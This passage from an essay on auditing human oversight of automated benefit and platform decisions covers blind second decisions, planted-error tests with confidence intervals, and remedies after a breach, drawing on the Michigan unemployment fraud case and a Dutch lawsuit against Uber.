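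A higher rate of disagreement is no better proof that staff are really deciding. Imagine two offices whose systems each propose 30,000 refusals, of which 3,000 are wrong. Staff in one office read the files and overturn 1,800 refusals, all of them wrongful. Staff in the other have heard that auditors dislike constant agreement, so they overturn 1,800 refusals at random. About 180 of those will be wrongful and the rest will be correct. Both offices report a disagreement rate of 6%, though the first corrects about ten times as many mistakes. Setting a quota of overrides would encourage staff to overturn refusals without reading the files.

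Blind second decisions are more informative. The auditor takes 200 cases that the system would refuse and gives them to caseworkers who see neither the system's output nor the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the first reviewers, who saw the output, awarded the benefit in 4 cases, and the blind caseworkers award it in those 4 and 26 others. This suggests that the output is swaying the first reviewers, but the blind caseworkers might be too generous. So a senior panel decides the 26 disputed cases, also without seeing the output. If the panel awards the benefit in 16 of them, the first reviewers missed at least 16 wrongful refusals and caught at most 4. At an hour a case, the second decisions take 200 hours, which is manageable once or twice a year.

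An auditor can test most directly whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting some. The auditor prepares files in which the system has wrongly refused a claim, for instance by counting the same wages twice, and adds them to the ordinary queue. Staff should know that the office does this but not which files are planted. The claimants should be invented, so that no real person's money depends on the test.

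Suppose reviewers catch 36 of 60 planted errors. The observed rate, *p*, is 36/60, or 60%. Sixty files are only a sample of what reviewers might have met, so the auditor also needs a range. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, where *n* is the number of planted errors, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/60) = 0.60 ± 0.12

or about 48% to 72%. If the auditor repeated the whole test many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the reviewers' true rate about 95% of the time.

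That range is so wide that the result wouldn't prove the office had broken a promise to catch 70% of errors, and it wouldn't rule out that reviewers miss half. Among 3,000 wrongful refusals, reviewers might correct anywhere from about 1,430 to about 2,170. Halving the width of the range would take 240 planted errors instead of 60. The formula also assumes that whether reviewers catch one error is unrelated to whether they catch the next. If one careless reviewer received 25 of the 60 files, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

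The auditor should also break down the total by type of error. Perhaps 30 of the planted files had a missing document and 30 had wages spread over the wrong weeks, and reviewers caught 28 of the first kind but only 8 of the second. The overall rate is still 60%, yet this office could repeat much of what happened in Michigan. The office needs to put payslips in the file, since telling everyone to be more careful would achieve little.

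The test should also include correct refusals, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch all 60 errors. If reviewers overturn 6 of 60 planted correct refusals, or a tenth, the office can weigh such mistaken payments against the wrong refusals that reviewers reverse.

### What a breach requires

An institution that discovers nobody considered a case should annul the decision and undo its effects, rather than have someone read the file and confirm the result. A benefits office would restart payments, stop any deductions from wages, and tell debt collectors and credit agencies that the debt no longer exists. A platform would reopen a driver's account, unless a human who has looked at the evidence decides that the driver is too dangerous to let back on the road in the meantime.

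Next, an official who didn't sign the old decision makes a new one. She should hear the person, work from the original documents and not use the machine's output. Otherwise she is likely to defend the existing result.

A human who reconsiders the case will sometimes reach the same result. If the institution then says that the breach made no difference, it should have to prove this, since its own failure is the reason nobody knows what a proper decision would have been. It may well be right about the money, because a driver who really did commit fraud would have lost his account anyway and has a poor claim to the fares he missed. But he was also owed a human decision and went without one, sometimes for months, and an apology and a modest payment seem about right for that. EU law doesn't guarantee the payment, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR gives a right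 to compensation only if the person suffered some damage, although the damage needn't be serious.

Returning the money isn't enough to put a wrong decision right, because it doesn't reverse the other losses the decision caused. Michigan had begun refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. By then, people had lost homes and cars, gone bankrupt and failed credit checks, as *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes.

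Bauserman and others sued in 2015 for these further losses. The agency argued that they had complained too late and that existing procedures gave them a remedy. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an equally protective remedy exists. A benefits appeal wasn't an equally protective remedy for the plaintiffs, because they were complaining that the agency had taken their property without hearing them. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have applied an earlier test, under which these plaintiffs could not claim damages. Whoever is right about Michigan's constitution, the majority's reasoning applies well beyond it. An institution that denied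 people a human decision can't defend itself by saying they could have appealed.

Michigan settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people shared the money, an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees. The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the settlement covered only those who had been forced to pay, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves. One of the three original plaintiffs had already dropped out because he missed a six-month deadline that ran from when the agency first took his property. Such a deadline is unfair to people who can't see how an institution made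 its decision. It should run from when they learn that no human considered their case.

Finally, the institution has to look for everyone else it treated the same way. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually did this well. It first reviewed the cases that the computer had decided alone, and in January 2017 it extended the review to cases that staff had handled, as it announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The extended review reversed about 9,900 more findings, which would have stood if the agency had assumed that human involvement made them safe.

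Without such a search, people have to organise one themselves. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* describes a lawsuit against Uber by a Dutch foundation, WIE International, on behalf of drivers in seven countries over automated pay and ride allocation. The foundation claims that Uber's system cut the hourly earnings of 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data, and wants Uber to stop, delete the data it used and pay damages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

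An institution can use the same records that prove a human considered a case to find cases that no one properly considered. If the benefits office finds that one caseworker confirmed 4,000 refusals in under a minute each, it can list those 4,000 people the same day. It should reopen all of their cases without waiting for complaints, starting with the claimants who have no other income.
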